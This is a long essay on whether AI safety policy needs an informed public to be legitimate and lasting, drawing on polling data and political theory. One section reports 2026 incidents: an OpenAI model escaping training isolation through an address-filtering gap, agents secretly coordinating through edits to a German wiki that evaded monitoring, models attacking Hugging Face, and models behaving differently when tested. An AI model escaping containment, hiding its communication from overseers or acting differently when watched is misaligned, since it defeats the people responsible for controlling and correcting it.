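# Does AI safety governance need an informed public to be legitimate and durable?

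## What the public knows about AI, and what "legitimate" and "durable" mean

AI safety governance is the laws, official standards, public institutions and company commitments that aim to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Part of it deals with harm from AI already in everyday use, such as unfair treatment of job applicants. A newer part deals with the harm that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, might do if people misuse it or lose control of it. The European Union and some American states have passed rules of both kinds since 2023, but few of the people who live under those rules could describe them.

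Whether that matters is two questions, which people often confuse. The first is whether a government may legitimately impose AI safety rules in the name of a public that does not understand AI. The second is whether those rules will stay in force when the government changes or when the companies they bind push back. Answering one does not settle the other, and answering either well requires some facts about what people know.

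### Four things a person may know

"Knowing about AI" can mean at least four things: knowing that AI exists, roughly how it works, what current systems can do, or which rules apply to it and who makes them. People can easily have one kind of knowledge without another. A lawyer who knows the EU's AI law article by article may have no idea how a chatbot forms a sentence, and a heavy user who knows a chatbot's quirks well may never have heard that any law applies to it.

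Awareness means having heard of a subject, even without understanding it. In an informed public, people also know enough about the facts, the choices and the decision-makers to judge a policy by their own values. They don't need engineering knowledge to do this. For example, to judge whether companies should have to report AI accidents, a voter needs to know that accidents happen and who would receive the reports, but not how neural networks work. How much people need to know depends on the decision, which is one reason they disagree about whether the public knows enough.

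Nearly all adults in the United States have heard of AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that, of 5,119 adults interviewed in February 2026, 48% had heard or read "a lot" about AI and another 48% "a little". Only 26% had answered "a lot" in 2022, but awareness now seems to have levelled off. Pew's figure was already 47% in 2025, though the 2026 figure is not strictly comparable because Pew dropped a short introduction to the question. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a finer scale. In February and March 2026, 78% of 1,330 adults had heard, read or seen at least "a moderate amount" about AI, and in June and July 76% of 1,320 had.

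The measure is also imprecise. About 1,240 people answered the Annenberg question in both rounds, and the correlation between their two answers was only 0.56, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some may have heard a lot more in the four months between rounds, but much of the change probably comes from how people read the answer scale on the day. Hearing about AI is also different from knowing about it, though the two are easy to confuse. In its own summary, Pew describes the 96% who had heard or read something as people who "know at least a little".

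### How it works, and what it can do

The Searchlight Institute, a think tank, surveyed 2,301 American adults about AI with the pollster Tavern Research in August 2025. The education scholar Punya Mishra analyzed the public dataset in *How do people think AI works?* (2026) and found that 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text. Only 39% knew that such systems learn to write by reading huge amounts of text; a third thought programmers had written down rules for them. Asked what a chatbot does as it answers, 28% correctly chose "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned", while 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". Another 21% chose prewritten scripts, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each reply.

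Those four answers add up to 100%, so the results include no "don't know" responses. Blind guessing would give each answer about 25%, so the 28% is hardly above chance, and the share who really understand the point may be a good deal smaller. The 45% is too large to be guesswork, so the database answer seems to reflect a real belief. The belief is understandable, because many chatbots do search the web before they reply. Someone who has watched one do so is mistaken about the model that writes the answer more than about the product she is using. Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot retrieves checked facts will trust it more than they should.

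Using AI tools does not seem to correct this misunderstanding. Among regular users in the Searchlight data, 27% picked the right answer and 44% the database, almost the same as everyone else. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a similar result from an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Their average score was 48%, though 59% said they understood the basics. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, and the average score was 49%. If respondents could only mark each statement accurate or inaccurate, guessing would have produced about the same scores; if they could also answer "not sure", 48% reflects more knowledge than that. Either way, daily users were much more confident than respondents overall but knew little more. The respondents were volunteers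 rather than a random sample, so the exact levels are less reliable than the comparison between groups.

Many people admit ignorance when a survey lets them. YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans in April what "LLM" stands for, and 34% chose "large language model" while 48% were not sure. This question tests vocabulary, and people can understand the technology without knowing the acronym. Outside the United States, most of the evidence comes from people's own estimates of what they know. In *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report that about half of respondents across 47 countries feel they do not understand AI or when and how it is used.

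People do better on questions about what AI does and gets wrong. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Two thirds (65.6%) agreed that AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question, and about three quarters that it may be wrong even when it sounds definite. People tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, but 67.6% also disagreed with the false statement that AI with an internet connection never makes things up. More than half had seen AI give them a wrong answer that sounded real, but fewer than half had heard anyone say that AI can "hallucinate", the term for this fault. In the Searchlight survey, 51% knew what the word means. So a fair number of people have encountered the fault without learning its name.

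This knowledge is useful, but it is about chatbots. Pew found that Americans most often think first of chatbots when they hear "AI" (29%, against 8% for robots and science fiction). Rules for frontier AI depend on other abilities, such as whether a model can break into a computer network or help someone make a pathogen, and on whether its makers can control it. The closest item in Eom and colleagues' survey is the claim that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do"; 41.5% agreed at least somewhat, a third disagreed and the rest took neither side. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for AI safety, asked 2,000 American adults about current capabilities and described their knowledge of AI as "broad, but not deep". Knowledge of capabilities also goes out of date quickly, and someone who had an accurate picture of these systems in early 2025 but never updated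 it would now be badly wrong.

### Which rules apply

People have less of this kind of knowledge than of the other three. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) found that 83% of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy that applied to AI in their own country. The survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Awareness ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic to 49% in China. The Czech figure was that low even though the EU's AI Act, a general law that sorts uses of AI by risk and puts duties on the riskier ones, had been in force there since August 2024. In the same study, 43% of people judged existing AI rules and safeguards sufficient, which means many of them were judging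 rules they did not know about.

Polls about one particular AI law are rare. In the clearest one, apparently from late 2024, Forsa asked 1,001 people in Germany, "Have you ever heard of the European AI regulation (EU AI Act)?" According to The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act*, 72% had not. At most 28% had therefore heard of it, while fewer than 17% of Germans told the Melbourne researchers that they knew of any AI rule at all. The two results are consistent if naming a law reminds some people of it and leads others to claim a little more than they know.

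Some businesses that the Act might bind had not heard of it either. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, reports in *Jedes vierte Unternehmen beschäftigt sich mit dem AI Act* (2024) that about a quarter of German companies had heard nothing of the Act in September 2024. KVK, the Dutch chamber of commerce, reports in *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act* that half of Dutch entrepreneurs did not know the law and 7% were well informed about it.

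American pollsters have more often asked whether people support a law than whether they have heard of it. When most have not, the answers can depend heavily on how the poll describes the law. In 2024 California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the most advanced models test them for catastrophic risks. In July, AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), from a think tank that favors AI regulation, described the bill as a requirement for safety tests and liability for catastrophes, gave arguments from both sides, and found 59% in support and 20% opposed. A month later, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) described it to 1,005 likely voters as creating a new state agency and exposing small startups to huge fines if they failed to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". It found 28% in support and 46% opposed, and did not ask whether respondents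 had heard of the bill. The samples and answer options also differed, so wording may not explain the whole gap, but few settled opinions would move by 31 points in a month. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in their review of the polling, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

Many Americans are also unsure which level of government should lead on regulating AI, even when they have a view on how much government has done. When Annenberg asked in early 2026 whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 33% were not sure. Only 1% were unsure whether government had so far done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI.

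### Is this ignorance unusual?

Americans also know little about politics in general, which suggests that these figures don't reflect a problem specific to AI. In *What Americans Know about Politics and Why It Matters* (1996), the political scientists Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter gathered more than 2,000 factual questions that pollsters had asked Americans over about half a century, on how government works, who holds office and what the policies are. Only 13% of the questions were answered correctly by at least three quarters of respondents, and only 41% by more than half. Knowledge had hardly changed since the 1940s, although far more people had been to college.

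Public knowledge of AI looks ordinary against that record, since a question that 28% or 39% of people get right falls among the majority of questions in the collection. The comparison is loose, because pollsters choose their questions and can make any public look well or poorly informed. A closer comparison is the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms that is about as old as the AI Act. EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, published survey results on it from several EU countries. Awareness was highest in Hungary, at 28%, and was 23% in Germany, a little below the German figure for the AI Act. An analyst on the project attributed Hungary's lead to a public dispute over how the government there was applying the law. If he is right, people learn about regulation through public disputes over it.

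Anyone who says that AI safety rules lack authority because voters do not understand them has to explain why the same does not hold for banking rules, drug approval or most other laws. One possible explanation is that the facts about AI keep changing, while a fact such as the number of senators per state stays the same for a lifetime. Another is that the potential harm from AI may be much larger, and a third is that the companies being regulated hold a great deal of the relevant knowledge. Each of these explanations needs more support than low survey scores alone. The comparison also leaves open whether ignorance is harmful. Delli Carpini and Keeter thought it did real damage, above all because knowledge was so uneven. Better-off and better-educated people knew more and were better able to vote in line with their own interests.

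### What makes a rule legitimate

Legitimacy is the right of a rule or institution to govern. Whether it has that right is a moral question that an opinion poll can't answer. For example, an AI company might decide what its chatbot will refuse to discuss with users in dozens of countries. Whether the company is entitled to make that decision depends on things like where its authority comes from and whether the people affected can object.

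Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a rule or institution is rightful. Surveys can measure it, but not reliably for AI rules. In the Forsa poll, 68% of Germans had little or no confidence that government policy would limit the harms of AI, yet most respondents had never heard of the main law written to do so. The Decoder attributes this lack of confidence to general distrust of politics rather than a judgment of AI policy, which is the more plausible reading. Social scientists in the tradition of Max Weber often use "legitimacy" to mean perceived legitimacy, while philosophers usually mean that the rule or institution is in fact rightful. The distinction matters because people can resent a fair rule or accept one that cheats them.

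In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided the moral idea of legitimacy in another way, into input and output legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from the public having had a say (government by the people), and output legitimacy comes from good results for the public (government for the people). Scharpf thought that the EU was weak on input, because Europeans did not see themselves as one people and so would not accept being outvoted by each other. He thought its claim to legitimacy had to rest mainly on solving problems that member states could not solve alone.

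The consultation before the AI Act illustrates input legitimacy and its limits. The Act puts its main mandatory requirements only on high-risk systems. Lima et al. (2026) report that 55% of industry and business respondents agreed with that approach, compared with 39% of citizens. Respondents chose to take part, so the 39% doesn't measure European public opinion. Still, the law took the approach that was more popular with business, and input legitimacy depends on whether citizens' input made a difference as well as whether they were consulted.

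Output legitimacy depends on results. For example, a rule might require developers to report dangerous behavior in a model before they release it. If the rule prevents a disaster, that is a reason to regard it as rightful even if no voter asked for it. But when no disaster happens, someone has to judge whether the rule worked or there was never any danger, and a public that knows nothing about the systems cannot make that judgment for itself. Relying only on results therefore still requires knowledge, either from the public at a later stage or from somebody else.

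### What makes a rule last

Durability is a policy's survival, in force and in substance, through changes of government, lobbying and shocks. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 failed the test in the plainest way: President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Survival in substance is harder to see. A testing law can stay on the books for decades after amendments have exempted every company that its authors had in mind.

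Salience is how much weight people give an issue when they vote or press politicians, as distinct from which side they take. In both rounds of Annenberg's survey, about two thirds of Americans said government had done too little to regulate AI, but that doesn't show how many would change their vote over it. Data centers, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on, look more likely to change votes. The share who strongly opposed new ones in their area rose from 31% to 44% between the two rounds, and strong opposition is closer to salience than a preference is, though still not the same thing.

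When an issue has little salience, most people rely on cues, which are signals from trusted people or groups that let them choose a position without studying the issue. The most common cue is a party's position. In early 2026, the parties were not sending very clear cues on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 24% of respondents thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Donald Trump, the largest such share among the survey's eight policy areas.

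A rule can be legitimate, durable, or both. The cases in the table are invented and based on the assumption, which not everyone accepts, that open debate and a lawful vote are enough to make a rule legitimate.

| | The policy lasts | The policy does not last |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate** | A legislature debates a law on testing frontier AI in public and passes it. Later governments of both parties keep it and enforce it. | A legislature passes the same law in the same way. The next majority repeals it after an industry campaign. |
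| **Not legitimate** | Leading AI companies settle the testing rules with a ministry in private, in a form that shuts out competitors. The rules stand for decades because hardly anyone knows of them. | A president orders tests that the law gives him no power to order. His successor cancels them within weeks. |

A law can be legitimate or durable without being both. Segregation laws in the American South lasted for well over half a century, while the states that passed them kept most of their Black citizens from voting. In 1988 Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, which expanded health insurance for older Americans, with large majorities from both parties. Congress repealed most of the act the next year, after many of the people it was supposed to help protested the charge that funded it.

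If legitimacy helps a policy last, it must do so through what people believe. Legislators may well keep a law that voters think is fair and would miss, but they don't keep one just because it meets a philosopher's standard. So the claim that AI safety policy needs an informed public to last is causal. Knowledge would have to change how rightful people think the policy is, or how much they care about it, and that would have to change what politicians do. The claim that the policy needs an informed public to be rightful could be true even if knowledge had none of these effects.

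Four answers to the two questions have serious defenders. Some hold that people cannot consent to rules about something they do not understand, so AI policy made without an informed public is not fully legitimate. Others hold that good results justify AI policy, and that experts are more likely to achieve and sustain them when the public pays little attention. A third view is that the public needs no detailed knowledge, because ordinary concern about AI and cues from people it trusts are enough to steer policy and defend it. A fourth is that a small group, chosen by lot to resemble the population and given time to learn, can make informed judgments on everyone else's behalf.

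## The view that consent requires understanding

The case for an informed public borrows an idea from medicine. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement before operating, and a signature on a form that she could not read does not count as agreement. Applied to AI safety policy, the argument runs:

1. Frontier AI exposes people to serious risks that they did not choose, and whoever decides how much of that risk to allow owes them a say.
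2. A say counts only if people can connect the options to their own values.
3. To do that, they need to know roughly what the options are, what each would probably lead to, and who is deciding.
4. Most people do not know these things about AI policy and have had no fair chance to learn them.
5. AI policy therefore has less authority over them than it would have if they had known, or had at least had that chance.

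Public ignorance may take away some of a law's authority but not all of it, because a law passed by an elected legislature keeps whatever authority the election gives it. The comparison with medical consent is also loose. A patient can refuse an operation for herself alone, but nobody can opt out of a pandemic, so each person gets a say in the policy rather than a veto over it.

The argument applies equally when there are no rules. If a government doesn't regulate AI companies, the companies decide how much risk everyone else will bear, and the public understands that decision no better than it would understand a law. So public ignorance is a reason to inform people, but not a reason to prefer the status quo to an AI bill.

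The surveys of what people know about AI rules support the first half of premise four, but they don't show whether people have had a fair chance to learn. That depends on what companies and governments tell them.

### Why a vote is not enough

The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the second premise its best-known form in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). One of his standards for a democratic process, alongside an equal vote and control of the agenda, is "enlightened understanding". Each citizen must have an adequate and equal opportunity to work out which choice would best serve her interests, within the time the decision allows. A government can meet this standard even if some citizens choose not to use that opportunity. It can also explain less before responding to a cyberattack than before passing a law that it has spent three years drafting.

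Dahl had already applied this thinking to nuclear weapons. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he argued that Americans had in effect handed decisions about these weapons to a small group of specialists, whose technical knowledge gave them no special competence on the moral questions involved. AI policy raises many such questions. Suppose that delaying a new model by six months would slow medical research but lower the chance that someone uses the model to make a pathogen. Engineers and biologists can estimate both effects better than voters can, though not well, but they are no better than voters at deciding how much medical progress to give up for a given gain in safety.

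The philosopher John Dewey thought that experts also lack some of the facts. He wrote *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) partly in reply to the journalist Walter Lippmann, who doubted that ordinary citizens could direct public affairs. Dewey answered that the person who wears a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. In his view, experts who lose touch with the public no longer know which problems need solving.

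Dewey's comparison of citizens to the wearer of a shoe, who knows where it pinches, works well for some harms of AI and badly for others. A nurse whose hospital uses software to set her shifts knows things about it that its designers do not. But a job applicant may never learn that a program rejected her, and nobody has yet lived through a pandemic engineered with AI. People whom AI harms or endangers often have to learn about it from someone else. If Dewey is right that they should get a hearing, they need that information first.

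### How much opinion would change

If informed people wanted the same policies as everyone else, public ignorance would make little difference to what governments ought to do. The political scientist Scott Althaus tried to measure how much their preferences differ in an article, "Information Effects in Collective Preferences" (1998), and a book, *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). He used the American National Election Studies, long surveys that record people's opinions and personal circumstances and test their factual knowledge of politics.

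Althaus fitted a statistical model that predicts a person's answer to a policy question from her knowledge score and characteristics such as education, income, age, sex and race. The model allows knowledge to be associated with more support for a policy in one group and less in another. He then set every respondent's knowledge score to the maximum, left her other characteristics unchanged, and computed the probability that she would favor the policy. The average of those probabilities is his estimate of the share of the public that would favor the policy if everyone were equally well informed.

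An invented example shows how that estimate can differ from a poll. Suppose half the population are tenants and half are homeowners. A fifth of the tenants are well informed, and 60% of those support a policy, compared with 40% of other tenants. Three fifths of the homeowners are well informed, and 50% of those support it, compared with 55% of other homeowners. A poll would find 44% support among tenants and 52% among homeowners, or 48% overall. If everyone held the views of their group's well-informed members, support would be 60% among tenants and 50% among homeowners, or 55% overall, which is a majority.

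The gaps Althaus found averaged roughly seven percentage points, and on some questions the majority position reversed. Neither party would have gained on every issue, because his simulated public was more liberal on social questions such as abortion but also wanted a smaller federal government.

These estimates assume that well-informed people think as their less informed neighbors would if they learned more. The two groups may differ in ways that the model leaves out, such as their interest in politics, and those differences may explain their opinions. The knowledge scores also come mostly from general questions, such as who holds which office, so a top score does not show that someone understands the policy at issue. Althaus could fill in missing knowledge only by looking at respondents who had it, so the method cannot show how opinion would change if people learned something that only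 an AI company knows.

### What only the companies know

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model got onto the public internet during training that should have kept it offline. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the model was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused training and evaluation of all its most capable models. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reported the pause on September 26. OpenAI had upgraded its security after its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, but the upgrades were insufficient. OpenAI published a longer account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on November 18.

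The public learned of the escape because OpenAI disclosed it, and the disclosure was useful. OpenAI admitted that its safety argument for the training had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), OpenAI also conceded in November that even several layers of isolation could not guarantee that more capable models would be contained. A voter can see why these admissions matter without knowing how internet addresses work, and can compare them with what politicians propose. In the week the pause became public, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

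Even simple facts about the event are hard for outsiders to check. 凤凰网 puts the pause at 11 days, which is the time from the escape to October 1. But Condon reports that OpenAI decided on the halt only hours after a separate disclosure on September 25, which would make the wider pause about half as long.

OpenAI had handled an earlier incident very differently. In May, its agents had used a German wiki as a message board. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that two outside researchers found 15,000 of the agents' edits by searching the open web, and that OpenAI had known about the incident without disclosing it. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stayed quiet for weeks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI knew even before the Hugging Face attack, partly because computers on its network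 had visited the wiki just before the agents' activity stopped. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that disclosure must be mandatory.

OpenAI responded in mid-September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which set out how it would report such behavior and came with six reports. But the framework is voluntary (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*), so OpenAI can still keep cases to itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU code OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event.

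On the consent view, Mowshowitz is right that companies should not make this choice. A company that creates a risk has a motive to hide evidence of it, and people cannot judge the risk if the company decides what they hear. Mandatory reporting has drawbacks, since some details would help attackers and too many trivial reports could make the serious ones hard to find. Those drawbacks are reasons to report some details only to a regulator and give the public a summary, not to let the company decide.

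Disclosure may also achieve less as models become more capable. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared his own ratings of six ways of governing AI, from courts' use of sentencing software to AI companies' voluntary commitments. For the sentencing software, the main obstacle to understanding is trade secrecy, which a disclosure rule could remove. But recent frontier models can detect when they are being tested and change their behavior, so even a developer that publishes every test result may not know how its model will act. Rost offers this pattern as a hypothesis. The public can still learn that developers are unsure, which is relevant to how much caution people want.

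### Recognizing how one is governed

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that people also need to know about the ordinary rules they live under. Abiri starts from the premise that AI systems already govern people, for example by ranking what they read and filtering their job applications. He says people must be able to "recognize, anticipate, and navigate" how they are governed. If a system gives someone no reason she can follow, even a correct decision looks arbitrary to her, and she has no basis for believing that anyone had the right to make it.

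Abiri's practical test is whether ordinary people can find the rules, understand what a system is doing in their own lives and foresee the results well enough to act. A bank that screens loan applications with AI might pass if it published a plain list of the factors it uses, announced changes in advance and had a person review disputed refusals. Applicants would not need to know how the model works, and Abiri does not aim for universal technical literacy.

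Abiri's argument is about perceived legitimacy, so it cannot establish the second premise, which is about moral legitimacy. He cites evidence that the two can differ. In a study of Chinese respondents by Fu, Xu and Zhang, giving policies legal form, without rights or independent courts, made them seem more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship. People who care about consent would not count that as a gain in moral legitimacy.

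His argument bears more directly on durability, because he holds that compliance and lasting policy depend on public recognition. His main example is social media, where platforms let far more people speak but still faced a backlash over who had given them the right to set the rules. The example is weaker than he suggests. The largest platforms kept their users and most of their power through that backlash, so an institution can apparently last a long time without public recognition.

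Abiri also warns that disclosure can lower trust when it exposes failures and offers no way to fix them. That is a problem for an institution that wants acceptance, but much less of a problem on the consent view, because people who learn of a real failure should trust the institution less.

### When governments asked

A government that invites comments on its plans gives people some chance to learn about them and respond. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined three such consultations on AI.

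| Consultation | How people could hear of it | Who answered | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024, on AI models that anyone can download | Speeches at Washington think tanks and a notice in the government's official journal | 326 comments, 74% of them from individuals | The final report did not show what effect the comments had |
| Colombia, 2024, on a roadmap for ethical AI | The ministry's website and social media, during a window of just over a week | 73 people, 57.5% of them from academia | The final text kept the structure and content of the draft |
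| Australia, 2023, on safe and responsible AI | Government websites, roundtables and a virtual town hall, over two months | 510 submissions; individuals sent 36% of the 447 public ones | The government tied its measures to comments and set up a temporary expert group |

The consultations drew about one submission for every 50,000 people in Australia, one for every 700,000 in Colombia and one for every million in the United States. Those who did hear of a consultation often found it hard to answer. The American notice had nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia's ministry announced the consultation on social media five days before it closed, without attaching the draft, and one respondent complained that the draft was hard to find. The final roadmap came out six days after comments closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had incorporated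 relevant contributions, but the roadmap did not identify any resulting changes.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was really responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, which named individual submissions and explained what it was doing about them. Low participation alone doesn't prove failure either, because a consultation is not a vote and a single good comment can expose a serious mistake. The American case is more troubling in one respect, because even commenters who got the result they wanted could not tell whether they had influenced it. Many anonymous commenters wanted the government to leave downloadable models open, and in July 2024 it recommended no immediate restrictions.

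The consultations support premise four mainly because so few people could have known that a decision was open. Australia's drew a larger response, perhaps because of Robodebt, a scheme in which the government had used automated calculations to claim welfare debts unlawfully. An official inquiry reported on the scheme during the consultation, and Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal made people more willing to take part. If so, Dewey's point about the shoe applies, since many Australians had felt the harm or heard from someone who had.

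### Would people use a fair chance?

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that most voters have little reason to learn about policy, because learning takes time and one vote almost never decides an election. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin (2012), in "What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?", estimated that an average American voter had about one chance in 60 million of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If electing the better president was worth $10,000 to her, her vote was worth about a sixtieth of a cent. That is too little to justify studying AI law, so ignorance is rational, and it seems unreasonable to make a law's authority depend on people informing themselves anyway.

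A vote is worth far more to someone who cares about other people. If the better president would be worth $10,000 to each of 300 million Americans, the same odds make her vote worth $50,000. But she still has a job and perhaps children, and AI is one of dozens of issues she might learn about.

Downs explains why people stay ignorant, but this does not show that their ignorance is harmless. A tenant may sensibly decide not to read a 60-page lease, but a landlord who hides a harsh term on page 48 has still taken advantage of her. The remedy is to shorten the lease. Similarly, rational ignorance is a reason to make AI policy easier to understand, and the people who write it can do more about that than voters can.

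A harder objection is that the standard would make most existing law illegitimate, including banking rules and drug approval, and a theory with that result is probably wrong. A defender could answer that all these laws have somewhat less authority than they would if the public were better informed. That answer is consistent, but it gives no reason to worry about AI in particular.

A better reply is that the standard requires people to have the opportunity to understand, not to be experts. Dahl asked only for such opportunities. American regulation of medical devices that use AI does fairly well by this measure. Rost notes that manufacturers must support their claims with evidence that any qualified person can review, and that the regulator's advisory committees work in public. Patients rarely read any of this material, but a suspicious doctor or journalist can. If OpenAI had not disclosed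 the September escape, nobody outside the company could have reviewed it.

The understanding that consent requires is also less technical than it may sound. In *AI Literacy*, Lund and Teel (2026) found that four teaching frameworks, including those of the US Department of Labor and UNESCO, mainly prepare people to use AI carefully. Lund and Teel would also teach who builds AI systems, how governments regulate them and how citizens can take part. They think people with modest technical skills can learn to question an AI system's assumptions, which even a highly skilled user may never do.

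Governments could meet this reply's standard too easily. Colombia's ministry published its draft, but that gave no real opportunity to people who never heard of it. A reasonable version would require that a curious person can find out in an evening, in plain language and before the decision, what a policy would do and who is making it. It would also require that independent people can see enough to warn everyone else. Otherwise, the public is left with what the philosopher Cristina Lafont calls "blind deference", obedience to people whose decisions it cannot check.

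This version requires much less than an informed public. Most people could remain ignorant of AI policy, as they are of banking rules, without weakening its authority, as long as they could learn about it if they chose and others were free to investigate. The two researchers who found the wiki edits investigated on behalf of people who would never have looked, but they could find the edits only because the agents had written on a public website. Outsiders may have nothing to search when something goes wrong inside a company's own systems.

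## The view that experts govern better with little public attention

People who would leave AI policy largely to experts prefer to have an inspector with a legal right of entry search a company's systems on the public's behalf. They think a rule has authority if it comes from institutions that answer to elected politicians and if it produces good results, even if most voters never hear of it. On durability, they claim that experts write and maintain policy better when few people are paying attention.

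### What is left for voters to judge

The classic defense of the first claim is Lippmann's *The phantom public* (1925). Lippmann followed public affairs for a living, but he could not meet democratic theory's expectation that he have an opinion worth expressing on every question before the country. He had never met anyone who could, including presidents and professors. He read a 500-page civics textbook that listed many public problems but did not explain how a citizen with a job and children could keep up with them. He argued that more schooling would not help, because problems appear and change faster than teachers can grasp them. AI fits that description unusually well because knowledge of what it can do goes out of date so quickly.

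Lippmann thought officials had an advantage over voters because they were insiders, who work on a problem all day and can act on it, and not because they were cleverer. An insider on one problem is an outsider to nearly everything else, which is why, he wrote, excellent car manufacturers often talk nonsense about politics.

He thought voters could not judge the merits of a technical dispute, so he left them only the job of judging whether the people in charge were following a settled rule or doing as they pleased, and supporting or opposing them accordingly. In the case of AI, voters would ask whether a company ran the tests for dangerous biological knowledge that it had promised to run, and what the regulator did if it had not. They would not ask whether the tests were any good.

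This is a much smaller job than the one Dahl gave citizens, but it still requires information from inside the company. Voters could not judge OpenAI's agents' use of a German wiki while the company kept quiet about it. Lippmann knew that hardly anyone reads official reports, and he relied on the few people with a reason to, such as the bankers, shippers and regulators who read the railroads' accounts. For frontier AI, those readers might be insurers and safety researchers, who can read only what companies disclose. His view therefore depends on disclosure almost as much as the consent view does, though for a smaller audience.

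### Why governments tie their own hands

Lippmann's insiders also need supervision. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, the political scientist Majone (1998) examined how to supervise independent agencies, which regulate areas such as mergers or water companies outside a minister's direct control. He thought governments create these agencies mainly to make their commitments credible. A government holds power only until the next election and cannot bind its successor, so nobody can safely plan around its promises. Majone found the usual explanation, expertise, insufficient because politicians can hire their own experts and manage to write very detailed tax law.

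An agency that never faces voters can make promises that companies believe when they decide whether to invest. A water company, for example, won't build a reservoir if it expects the government to win votes later by forcing its prices below cost, because it can't take the reservoir elsewhere. It can believe such an agency's promise about prices. Majone notes that nearly thirty American states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, and that some economic historians think they did so to stop cities from exploiting utility companies. Similarly, an AI company will spend less on safety testing if it expects the next government to drop the requirement.

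Majone also saw a problem with delegation: elected politicians can give an agency their powers but not their legitimacy, so the agency has to establish its own. It can do that by pursuing a narrow goal that others can measure its results against, giving reasons for its decisions and answering to the courts. Politicians should also be able to overrule it, but doing so should be public and politically difficult. In Germany, the economics minister can allow a merger that the cartel office has blocked, but he must first obtain the opinion of a second independent body, and his intervention is public. When Majone wrote, ministers rarely overruled the office.

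This scheme suits some parts of AI policy better than others. Majone held that when an agency's decision has serious consequences outside its own field, such as for employment, only politicians who answer to voters should settle the conflict of values. So an agency could decide how to test a model for dangerous abilities, or how quickly a company must report that a model has escaped. But by Majone's standard, politicians should make many of the biggest decisions in AI safety, such as whether to hold back a model that would speed up medical research.

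The American version of the scheme has also lost its main legal support. Majone relied on Humphrey's Executor, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that stopped presidents from firing members of independent commissions over policy disagreements. The Court abandoned that decision on June 29, 2026. Sherman (2026) reports in *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* that presidents may now fire the heads of such agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Congress could still create an AI safety agency, but it probably could not stop a president who disliked the agency's findings from firing its leaders.

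### Central banks

The Federal Reserve sets interest rates without taking orders from the president or Congress, for the reason Majone gave. A president facing an election would like low rates, which encourage spending before the vote and tend to push up prices after it.

In an Ipsos (2022) survey of 1,015 American adults, 7% said they knew a lot about the Fed's responsibilities, and 54% said they knew not very much or nothing at all. Most people nevertheless seem content with the Fed's independence from politicians. According to Reuters' *Americans say keep politics out of the Fed* (2015), most people did not know who ran the Fed. Only 24% wanted Congress to have detailed oversight of it, while more than twice as many wanted politicians to leave it alone.

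That support may be shallow. DiGiuseppe, Garriga and Kern (2025), in *Information, Party Politics, and Public Support for Central Bank Independence*, ran a survey experiment during the 2024 presidential campaign. They told some respondents that the president would gain influence over monetary policy if the Fed lost independence. Their support for curbing the Fed fell by up to 40% of a standard deviation, a sizable effect for a single fact. The effect was weaker among people who had also read that their own party's candidate was likely to win. After Trump's victory, Democrats in the sample became more supportive of the Fed's independence and Republicans became less supportive.

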